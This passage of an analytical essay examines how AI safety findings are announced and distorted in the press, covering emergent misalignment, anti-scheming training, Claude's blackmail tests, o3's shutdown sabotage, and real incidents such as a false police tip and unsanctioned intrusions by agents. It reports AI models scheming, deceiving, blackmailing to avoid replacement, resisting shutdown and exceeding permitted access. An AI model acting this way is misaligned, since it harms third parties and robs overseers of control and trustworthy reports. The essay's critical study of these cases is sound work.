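Owain Evans, a co-author, announced the paper on X. In his first post, he wrote that the team had trained the model on insecure code, that the resulting model is "anti-human, gives malicious advice, & admires Nazis", and that they could not fully explain this. The post accurately described things the model had done and included the most important part of the setup. But it gave neither the 20% nor the 6%, so a reader could easily have imagined that the model behaved like this all the time.

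Boing Boing (2025) quoted the post the next day and opened its story by reporting that ChatGPT "also became a Nazi" when researchers covertly trained it to write insecure code. The story mentioned the 6,000 training examples. However, the researchers had trained their own copy of GPT-4o, so nobody using ChatGPT was talking to the misaligned model.

The missing rate also made the finding harder to check. In *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, outside researchers trained GPT-4o on the same data and asked it what it would do as ruler of the world. To their surprise, it talked about kindness and empathy centres. If about 20% of answers are misaligned, most will be harmless, so one harmless answer is only weak evidence against the original paper. Anyone who expected every answer to be sinister would take it as much stronger evidence.

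The replication concluded that the extra training had removed the model's filters rather than given it bad values. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), summarizing later research, notes that such models can still refuse direct requests for harmful help. This is one reason to doubt the replication's conclusion, since a model without filters would be expected to comply.

That summary also shows the effect was not limited to GPT-4o or to code. Researchers produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. A very small change to a model's weights could be enough. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. The announcement's central claim has therefore held up well, and the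 gap between 20% and 6% already showed the unevenness.

Both figures would have fitted in the first post, along with a link:

> We trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning users. It then gave misaligned answers, such as praising Nazis, to unrelated questions. It did so about 20% of the time on questions we selected and 6% on a set we fixed in advance. We can't fully explain why.

Journalists would probably still have put the Nazis in the headline, but anyone who read the post would have known that most of the model's answers were nothing like that.

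## How AI companies coordinate a research release

A large AI company usually announces a safety result with a paper, a blog post and several threads on the same day, and sometimes a video, whereas one co-author could announce emergent misalignment with a single thread. Outside partners may post their own descriptions of the work at the same time. Readers can check the threads against the paper straight away, but someone who sees half a dozen descriptions of the finding may not notice that most come from one company.

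### The parts of a launch

The company often briefs reporters under embargo, which means they see the work early and promise not to publish before a set time. At that time, the company puts the paper or system card online with the blog post. It normally posts its thread within minutes, and then staff and partners post theirs. The table shows a typical arrangement, though each company has its own.

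| Part | Main readers | Who usually has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Paper or system card | Researchers, evaluators, policy specialists | The authors and the company, which checks for confidential or dangerous details |
| Blog post | Reporters, customers, officials | Communications staff, after the researchers check it |
| Company thread | The company's followers | Communications staff |
| Staff threads | Other researchers | The employee, within company rules |
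| Video | People who won't read the post | Communications staff |
| Partner's post | The partner's own followers | The partner, within its contract |
| Press stories | The general public | The reporter and editor |

Few people read a system card, but a single passage from one can reach millions, as happened with the card for Claude Opus 4. Threads by staff are often the best place to ask a technical question because the person who ran the experiment may answer, though that person works for the company and may own shares in it.

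An embargo gives reporters time to read the paper and call outside experts. It also lets the company choose which reporters get that time, and everyone else has to catch up after the first stories are out.

### The scheming release of September 2025

On 17 September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, announced a method for reducing scheming. Scheming means that a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Balesni, Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, linked to the other parts of the release:

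- a paper on arXiv
- a blog post by OpenAI and another by Apollo
- a Twitter thread
- a small website with transcripts of the models' behaviour

The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 simulated situations unlike those used in training. They counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

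OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives its main result as about a 30-fold reduction. The arithmetic is right, but further down, the post reports a much smaller effect in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. There, the training reduced deception, such as falsely claiming to have fixed code, by a little more than half.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
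|---|---|---|
| Covert actions by o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions by o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% |
| o3 mentions being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini mentions being tested | 0.9% | 5.5% |

OpenAI warns that it measured deception in conversations differently, so the two reductions are not directly comparable. It does not fully understand why the reduction in conversations was smaller. One possible reason is that models behave better when they recognise a test, and the conversations may have looked less like tests.

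The last two rows of the table come from Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). Apollo showed that o3 takes fewer covert actions when it reasons about being tested. The figures give a rough limit on how much of the improvement this reasoning could explain. After training, o3 mentioned being tested in 4.5% of cases. Even if it would have acted covertly in all of them, its rate would have been about 4.9%, still well below the 13% before training. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives 5.8%, against 8.7% before training, so recognising tests could explain much more of its improvement. The limit does not hold if the models recognise tests without mentioning it, which either may do.

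Neither organisation hid the problems. OpenAI mentioned "rare but serious failures" immediately after the 30-fold figure. Apollo did not use that figure at all, and concluded that the method as studied "is not sufficient for future models". It also described two experiments that OpenAI's post left out:

- The researchers first trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor. The new training mostly suppressed this goal, but with further probing they could still find cases where the model pursued it.
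- More training in skills such as coding, done after the anti-scheming training, raised o4-mini's covert actions from 0.3% to 0.8%.

Apollo's post left out the result on realistic conversations. People had to read both posts or the paper to learn all the main limitations.

The wording also became looser. OpenAI's post introduces covert actions as a proxy for scheming but later calls the same percentages "scheming propensity". The next day, The Cognitive Revolution released *Can We Stop AI Deception?* (2025), a two-hour podcast with Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn. The episode description refers to reducing "AI scheming behavior by 30x". Crouse's *AI Might 'Scheme' Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research* (2025) was more cautious about the result, but its headline left out Apollo.

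Hobbhahn used the attention to explain what could go wrong. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, interviewed him two days after the release. Hobbhahn argued that models may be learning to recognise tests faster than researchers are improving the tests. In October he gave a talk with the sceptical title *Can you just train models not to scheme?*

A first post could have included the weaker result and the main doubt:

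> Anti-scheming training cut covert actions in our tests about 30-fold. In realistic chats, it cut deception less, from 31% to 14%. The trained models also mentioned more often that they were being tested, which may explain part of the drop.

Apollo's involvement makes the result more credible, but it was not an independent check. Apollo led the evaluations and also built training environments. It needed to read the models' hidden reasoning, and OpenAI gave it limited access during the project. Other researchers could study the published transcripts, but they could not repeat the analysis of hidden reasoning without similar access.

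### Anthropic's disclosure of October 2026

A company announcing bad news has to decide how soon to tell the people affected, and how much to tell everyone else. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, about actions its Claude models had taken on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get past limits on a tool.

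In one case, Anthropic told a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page with a Philadelphia police tip form about an unsolved murder, the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page did not describe a suspect. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

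| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the false tip |
| Late September | Anthropic discovers the incidents |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the Philadelphia police |
| 8 October | Anthropic tells the State Department about 20 visa applications submitted by a model |
| 9 October | The tip becomes public, and Anthropic publishes its report |

The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", though the delay was actually 81 days. If Anthropic discovered the tip with the other incidents in late September, it took about two months to notice what its model had done and another week or two to tell the police. The first delay is more worrying, because Anthropic can't report an incident it hasn't detected. The company turned off live internet access for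 all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

Anthropic did not fully control the announcement. It had told the police that a report would come out on Friday, and CBS News covered the police's account that day before the report came out. Anthropic had chosen not to name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The second reason makes more sense for a server with a software flaw than for a public tip form.

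A State Department official gave the details of the visa applications, saying that none had been processed and that nobody had hacked the department's systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). So the public learned the two most memorable details from government agencies.

Curi and colleagues note that the report came out late on a Friday. Organisations often release bad news then because fewer people are paying attention. But the timing is weak evidence of a wish to avoid attention, since waiting until Monday would have lengthened a delay the police were already complaining about.

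News outlets still covered the story, under much stronger headlines than Anthropic's "unintended model actions". Moon (2026) was titled *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, and Landymore (2026) *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. "Break into" may fit the server case, but not the tip or the visa applications, which went through public forms. Anthropic's title is accurate, but it doesn't mention that police or government agencies were involved.

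The White House responded the same day. Its Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, announced that AI companies must immediately report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It did not explain what would happen to a company that failed to do so.

### What outsiders can check

On the day of a release, the company has the model and the data, and it has often had weeks to prepare. Outside experts may have an hour before a reporter's deadline, and they usually have to rely on the company's description of what happened. There can also be too much material to check, as when OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts in one day in October 2026.

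A company's first account can change, as an earlier series of disclosures by Anthropic shows. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. According to The Decoder, Anthropic classed the incidents as operational errors rather than alignment failures, because the models had reasonably assumed the real systems were part of a simulation.

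The office of US Rep. Casar sent Anthropic questions, then a second letter listing those it had not fully answered. One question was whether the three incidents were the only ones. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 September, disclosed a fourth. Anthropic's first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some with internet access, which staff found while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

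Anthropic also changed its interpretation. It edited one transcript to make clearer that the systems were real, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic now described Claude's actions as misaligned, though narrow in scope and unlikely in ordinary use. For almost six weeks, people outside the company had been debating an incomplete account, and they could not run that test themselves until Anthropic released the transcript.

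Outsiders are in a stronger position when they run the tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 test runs. AISI had the records and published its report on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October, alongside an independent report.

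### What evaluators may publish

Most outside evaluators need the company's permission to see unreleased models or internal records, so their contracts affect what the public can learn. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

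OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

A delay can matter even if the company changes nothing in the report. A critical evaluation that comes out three weeks after a launch will miss many of the people who saw the announcement. Even if the company can only request a delay, an evaluator that hopes to keep its access may find it hard to refuse. Evaluators should state in their first post whether the company asked for any delay or redaction.

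Redactions can also change what a reader concludes. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There may have been good reasons to withhold the examples, but the public version gave readers too favourable an impression of the monitoring. Readers know this only because METR could see the examples and was free to describe their effect.

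### OpenAI's purchase of TBPN

OpenAI also bought TBPN, a technology programme that covers AI news, in April 2026. John Coogan and Jordi Hays host it live for three hours every weekday. Before the purchase, its guests included the heads of Meta and Microsoft.

In OpenAI's announcement (2026), Fidji Simo, the company's chief executive of applications, wrote that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us". She promised that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. But TBPN would report to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, and Simo also wanted its team to help with communications and marketing outside the show, which would make it hard for TBPN to remain independent.

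Another problem is that TBPN would depend on OpenAI for funding after the sale. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reports that the show was profitable and had hoped to earn $15 million from advertising in 2026, but would wind down its advertising business. Axios also doubted whether rivals would keep coming on as guests. Coogan answered that the hosts could say whatever they wanted because the show is live, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on X that he did not expect them to go any easier on the company.

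TBPN's hosts may well keep criticising OpenAI, but viewers would find it harder to notice a subject that never comes up or a critic who is never invited. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that OpenAI's purchase of the show matters most because it puts the company closer to where people form their opinions. A safety researcher invited onto TBPN can still reach people who build AI systems, and should mention that OpenAI owns the show when sharing the clip.

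### Public record and publicity

These launches have benefits. The Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them, and they might never have found it among the spam. A clear blog post also helps legislators and reporters who would struggle with a technical paper. OpenAI's post included the disappointing result on realistic conversations, which the company could have left out.

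The same releases are also marketing. In its post on scheming, OpenAI praised improvements in GPT-5, then its newest model, and said it had no evidence that models in use could suddenly start scheming in seriously harmful ways. Anthropic presented its October report as part of an effort to be transparent, and described the real-world impact as minimal. A company can believe what it says and still benefit from being the first to tell the public. Reports of alarming behaviour can also help sell a model by making it seem powerful.

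A company's motives are hard to establish, so it is more useful to judge a release by what other people can do with it. Critics can challenge the company's interpretation if it publishes transcripts, exact prompts and unfavourable figures. By this standard, the scheming release was fairly good, although nobody outside the project could check the hidden reasoning in full. Anthropic's October report documented important failures but gave outsiders less to examine, partly because Anthropic left out details to protect other organisations.

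Researchers who work with a company have the most influence before the project starts. They can ask for a written right to publish their own post on launch day, including results the company's post omits, and for a limit on how long the company can delay their paper. They should also ask to see the company's thread in advance.

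## Viral stories of AI blackmail, deception and resistance to shutdown

A company can't choose which sentence of a system card people repeat, even if it plans its blog post, threads and press briefings. Within a few days in May 2025, two stories spread far beyond the people who follow AI research. In one, Anthropic's newest model had blackmailed an engineer. In the other, an OpenAI model had refused to let itself be shut down. Both were decontextualised anecdotes, true details from real experiments that most people heard without the conditions of the experiment.

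### How a test becomes an anecdote

These stories usually begin with a test that researchers built to provoke bad behaviour. If a model does something harmful once in a million conversations, ordinary testing probably won't reveal it before release, but millions of users will. Testers therefore give the model a goal, a threat to that goal and a tempting but wrong way to protect it, and they may block the honest alternatives.

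To judge the risk, a reader needs to know both the resulting percentage and how often a model encounters such a situation. If one work session in a million resembled the test, and the model misbehaved in 84% of those, it would misbehave in fewer than one session in a million. Nobody knows how often such situations actually occur, and they could become more common as people give AI agents more access to their email and files.

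Next, somebody posts the most vivid detail without the setup. An affair is easier to remember and quicker to describe than the wording of an instruction. A headline writer who has seen the post then puts the behaviour in the present or future tense, which makes the result of one experiment sound like something the product does regularly.

### Claude Opus 4 and the 84% figure

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the system card's passage about blackmail on his blog. The testers had the model play an assistant at a fictional company and showed it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with a new AI system and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened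 to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead.

The 84% figure is the rate at which the model attempted blackmail in one version of the test, where the emails stated that the new system shared the model's values and was more capable. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system did not share those values. Anthropic had therefore quoted a version that gave the model comparatively little reason to object to its replacement. That makes the result more worrying than the same rate in a worst case would be, but readers who see only the figure can't tell which version it came from.

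Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived" and explained that it denied the model ethical options. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude 4 You*, a newsletter post from the week of the release, said the behaviour was nearly impossible to trigger without trying. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* put the 84% in its headline without mentioning the scenario. People who shared the article for its headline left out what the article itself said. It warned that the figure "requires context", quoted the instruction about long-term consequences, and pointed out that 84% was not the highest rate.

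The same headline reported that Claude engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model. The finding came from Apollo Research's tests of an early version of Opus 4, a detail that *A safety institute advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic's Claude* included in its title. Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had announced the company's own assessment in a 34-post thread, where the first finding was that the team had seen no evidence of systematic deception. Someone who saw only the PC Gamer headline would have formed the opposite opinion of the model from someone who saw only the top of Bowman's thread.

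### The whistleblowing post

Another of Bowman's posts that day, which BGR reproduced in full, caused more anger than the blackmail. Bowman wrote that if Claude thinks a user is doing something "egregiously immoral", such as faking data in a drug trial, it will contact the press or regulators, try to lock the user out of their computer systems, or do all of these.

Anthropic had seen this behaviour in tests where the model could run programs from a command line and had been told to "take initiative", "act boldly" or something similar. The company also warned in its report that such interventions could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information. Bowman's post mentioned the command line but not the instruction. It also addressed the reader as "you" and used the word "will", so a business customer could reasonably have read it as describing what the product would do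 in their office.

Bowman deleted the post, saying that people were pulling it out of context, that the behavior was not a new feature, and that it was "not possible in normal usage". VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities* quotes a reworded version that restored the conditions, a prompting style that was "unusual but not super exotic" and unlimited access to tools, but did not satisfy the critics.

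Bowman was right that people misread the finding, but the original post had left out the most important context. The two corrections are also in tension. If the prompting style is not very exotic, some developers will eventually use it, and they may think of it as normal. The reworded post describes the risk better and would have fitted in the same space.

### Anthropic's explanation a year later

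In May 2026, Anthropic published an account of why its models had blackmailed people in tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

- The training meant to make the model helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded the behaviour.
- The model had generalised badly from other training, such as training in skills.
- The safety training had gaps, and in those gaps the model fell back on what it had learned earlier from huge amounts of text.

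They now think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, but in the blackmail test it could act on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued as an AI in such a story might, drawing on the science fiction in its training data.

Several experiments support this. In a related test of whether the model would sabotage research, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training were tied to the name. Further training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

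The evidence is not conclusive. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rather than Opus 4, the model in the headlines. And even if good stories reduce a behaviour, bad stories may not have caused it.

Some coverage dropped the conditions from this explanation too. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a post on X in which Anthropic named internet text about evil AI as the "original source" and added that later training had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) mentions only the fiction. A reader could conclude that novelists were at fault, but Kutasov and colleagues had mainly described a gap in Anthropic's own training.

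A reassuring number can mislead in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate of close to zero would make a good headline, but Anthropic had trained the model on artificial scenarios much like the test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general. They got better results by training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice, which matched the improvement from the artificial scenarios with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

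### The thread about o3

Two days after the release of Opus 4, Palisade Research posted a thread about OpenAI's o3. Palisade had asked models from several companies to solve a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. In one version of the experiment, the researchers had told the model beforehand to allow itself to be shut down, and in the other they had said nothing beforehand about shutdown.

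With the instruction, o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, compared with 79 of 100 without it. The gap is too large to be due to chance. By a standard calculation, the data are compatible with true rates of about 3% to 14% with the instruction and 70% to 86% without it.

The figure of 79 shows that o3 usually put the maths first when it had no instructions about a shutdown. The figure of 7 shows that it sometimes disobeyed a direct instruction, which is rarer and more serious. The instruction prevented about nine-tenths of the interference, so the result is also evidence that o3 mostly did what people told it to.

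Palisade opened by saying that o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism "even when explicitly instructed: allow yourself to be shut down". This was true, but the statement gave no sabotage rates. Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* ended its headline with "and it refused". The article mentioned that there were 100 runs, but someone who saw only the headline would assume that o3 refused every time.

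Other writers made plain mistakes. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 model defied shutdown commands in autonomy test* reported that o3 was the only model to interfere repeatedly, although OpenAI's codex-mini did so too. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI's o3 Sabotaged Its Own Kill Switch 79 Times Out of 100* (2026), which appeared eleven months after the thread, gave 79 as the figure for the version with the instruction, when the correct figure was 7. This mistake is easy to make because people who remember the larger number and the more shocking condition will tend to put them together.

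| Finding | Conditions | What circulated |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs | Fictional company, no ethical way to avoid replacement, an instruction to think about its goals | Claude "will resort to blackmail" (PC Gamer's headline) |
| Opus 4 reported users to the authorities | Command-line access and an instruction such as "act boldly" | It will report you if it thinks you are doing something immoral (Bowman's deleted post) |
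| o3 interfered in 7 of 100 runs | An instruction to allow shutdown | Explicitly told to shut down, "and it refused" (Live Science's headline) |
| o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs | No instruction about shutdown | 79 of 100 despite the instruction (Intelligibberish) |

The story spread widely. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative media-monitoring project, reported that Elon Musk had replied to the research with one word, "Concerning". It also listed coverage by NBC News, The Telegraph and Breitbart, and an opinion article in The Wall Street Journal headed "AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public database of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *OpenAI o3 Model Defies Shutdown Commands and Exposes Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (OECD, 2025), has an AI-generated summary that merges Palisade's test with a different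 researcher's unrelated discovery of a software flaw. The database reasonably classified the test as a possible future hazard and noted that nobody had been harmed. But readers of the title might think that one model had done both things in a single escape attempt.

One careful summary, in Clark's (2025) newsletter *Import AI 414*, appeared two days after the thread and described the two experiments separately. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models did better in the comparison than OpenAI's, so he had both an interest in the story and the knowledge to tell it accurately.

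### Were the instructions ambiguous?

Commenters soon objected that Palisade's researchers had told o3 to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown, and that it could not do both. Perhaps o3 had guessed wrongly about which instruction mattered more and was not defying anybody.

Palisade answered in July 2025 with a longer report, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, and released its code and transcripts. It had tried four clearer wordings of the shutdown instruction, which reduced the interference but often did not end it. The strongest gave allowing shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". When Palisade told codex-mini to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", the model still interfered in 47% of runs.

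Palisade also tested whether the models were trying to survive. When it added a warning that the model would never run again after the shutdown, all the models tested interfered with the shutdown substantially more. That looks like self-preservation, though Palisade thought the models had probably recognised such an unrealistic warning as fiction. When asked to explain themselves, the models often answered that they had wanted to finish the task, but models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable. A member of the team wrote in the discussion under the report that a survival drive was mostly not a good explanation. Palisade concluded in the report that the models of the time posed "no significant threat".

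One commenter suggested that the models were behaving as they had in training, where an automatic grader rewards them for completing tasks. To test this, the commenter rewrote the instructions to make clear that allowing a shutdown earned the points. With this wording, adding the warning about never running again did not noticeably increase interference, though it should have if the models had a strong drive to survive.

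Researchers at Google DeepMind were running a similar investigation at the same time. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda rebuilt the maths test and ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 1,000 times for each version:

1. With no advance instruction about shutdown, the model went along with it immediately in 7% of runs.
2. With an instruction to comply, it did so in 84% of runs.
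3. With an instruction that shutdown took priority over the maths, and an explanation of what to do next, it complied every time.
4. It still complied every time when the researchers added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model.

The clarified instructions also worked every time on o3 and o4-mini. All three models complied as well when the shutdown came after they had finished the maths and no longer conflicted with the task.

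The figures 7 and 84 measure compliance here, but in the viral stories they happen to measure bad behaviour. The DeepMind researchers also used a stricter standard than Palisade. They counted a run as a failure unless the model complied at once, even if it only looked around first, so their 16% failure rate in the second version is not comparable with Palisade's 7 of 100.

After 1,000 runs with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and after 500 runs about 0.6%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that resistance might reappear with more runs or in a modified test. They found that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than their own, which they take as further evidence that the models are very sensitive to wording. They think the test shows a risk of accidents from unclear instructions, but is too noisy to show much about whether models want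 to survive.

A critic in the comments thought this missed the point. For decades, researchers have worried that an AI pursuing almost any goal will have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. On this view, a model that interferes with a shutdown to finish some maths is behaving as the theory predicts. Clearer instructions can suppress the behaviour in one case, but nobody can write an instruction for every harmful shortcut a capable model might find. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a model can interfere with a shutdown because it would prevent a particular task, without having a general tendency to preserve itself. The first explanation is enough to account for the test result, so the test adds no evidence of a general tendency.

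I find the DeepMind argument about motive persuasive, and the critic's argument about danger as well. An operator who needs to stop a runaway agent will not care much whether it resists out of fear or diligence. The headlines were wrong to suggest an AI fighting for its life, but a model that sometimes keeps working after someone has told it to allow a shutdown is a real problem.

### The 2026 reassessment

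Palisade later extended the test to 13 models. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the results as part of a wider argument about whether AI threatens human survival. Without any instruction about shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted it in 88% to 95% of runs. When told to allow shutdown, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs and o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Telling Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if that interrupted the task reduced its rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when Grok 4 was told that shutdown came before everything else.

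Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will. What he doubts is the step from there to models that would resist when their actions were leading to a catastrophe. He gives four reasons:

- Nothing harmful was at stake in the maths test.
- It is a single study of a single task.
- Most of the remaining problem lies with one model, Grok 4, and the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance.
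- The DeepMind work suggests that clearer instructions would reduce resistance further.

The first reason is the strongest, but it can also support the opposite view, because some models interfered with shutdown even though they had almost nothing to gain from finishing a few sums. The third needs a qualification, because Palisade's July report had found a high rate in codex-mini as well. The second was fair when Thorstad's paper came out in June 2026, but researchers have since begun to address it. In October, *ShutdownMod* (2026) tested seven models on six kinds of shutdown request, each inserted at ten points in each of 150 programming tasks and recorded work sessions. It ran 63,000 tests and reported rates separately for each model and each type of work.

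None of these refinements spread as widely as the original thread. The warning "o3 resisted in 2% of runs when told to comply, but Grok 4 resisted in 72%" is more useful than "AI refuses to shut down" because it specifies which model to worry about and in what circumstances.

### What reached Congress

Both stories reached the US Congress within two weeks, before Palisade's full report or the DeepMind reply came out. At a House Oversight Committee hearing on 5 June 2025, Rep. Scott Perry cited Palisade and Apollo Research. According to the House transcript, he listed codex-mini, o3 and "o4", described models that ignored shutdown commands, and said that Claude 4 had tried to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. He then questioned whether the government should be using such systems in nuclear security.

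Perry said that these things had happened in tests and "on occasion", details that some headlines left out. But he did not give the rates or the researchers' instructions to the models, and he did not distinguish between experiments by different organisations on different models. Linda Miller, the witness who answered, talked about frameworks for responsible AI, and nobody in the exchange asked for the rates or the instructions.

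Later that month, in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) described the blackmail scenario to another House committee. He said that Anthropic had produced the behaviour in "an extreme experimental situation" and had not seen it in the real world, and that models from every major AI company behaved similarly when tested. His summary was accurate, which shows that the experimental conditions can be explained to politicians in a few sentences. However, Clark also argued that America could manage this kind of risk but could not manage it in China. The experiment does not support this claim, because it did not compare how the two countries handle AI.

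Palisade Research later counted Perry's remarks as a success, quoting them in an appeal for donations alongside a list of media coverage. It also reported that members of Congress had cited its work repeatedly. In the same appeal, Palisade admitted that current research on model behaviour "mostly produces existence proofs", which reveal less than it would like about when and why models act as they do. An organisation that raises money partly by citing its press coverage has an incentive to lead with shocking results, but Palisade deserves credit for publishing the less shocking ones as well.

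### Moltbook and an older scare

The viral stories about Claude and o3 described real behaviour but left out the conditions under which it occurred. Some of the behaviour reported from Moltbook in early 2026 was itself doubtful. Moltbook is a discussion site where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch. Soon after it opened in January, screenshots spread on X in which agents appeared to be planning ways to talk without humans listening.

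Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, investigated three of the most popular screenshots. He traced two to accounts whose human owners were promoting messaging apps for AI agents, and the third showed a post that did not appear to exist. Stewart's institute warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, so he had little reason to play down alarming evidence. The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had no reliable way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person, and that about 17,000 people were behind its 1.5 million registered agents.

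Language models probably wrote many of the posts on Moltbook, but each agent's owner could tell it what to write about, and readers could not see those instructions. Even an authentic screenshot from the site was therefore much weaker evidence than a transcript from Anthropic or Palisade.

Stories like these are older than ChatGPT. In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained two chatbots to negotiate with each other, and the bots drifted into a repetitive kind of English. The researchers changed the setup because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, but news outlets reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm because they had invented a secret language.

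### Lost context does not make a finding false

Nobody told Claude to blackmail anyone, but critics who discover the conditions a headline left out often say "They told it to do that." This is usually as inaccurate as the headline. In Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, which discusses Anthropic's follow-up study of June 2025, one person reports a test suggesting that the self-preserving behaviour depended on a single line of the instructions. That helps explain the cause, but the same person pointed out that many real instructions will be badly thought out. A company could easily write a similar line without foreseeing the result.

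In the follow-up study, Anthropic tested 16 models and found that the problem was not unique to its own, as Willison noted in *Agentic Misalignment*. A year later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four further failures in leading models acting as agents: sabotaging code, assisting with fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. These failures also occurred in tests, but the models were newer, and their developers had known about the blackmail result for a year.

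Real incidents had also occurred by then. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police the same month was a smaller example of an agent acting on a real website in a way its developer had not intended.

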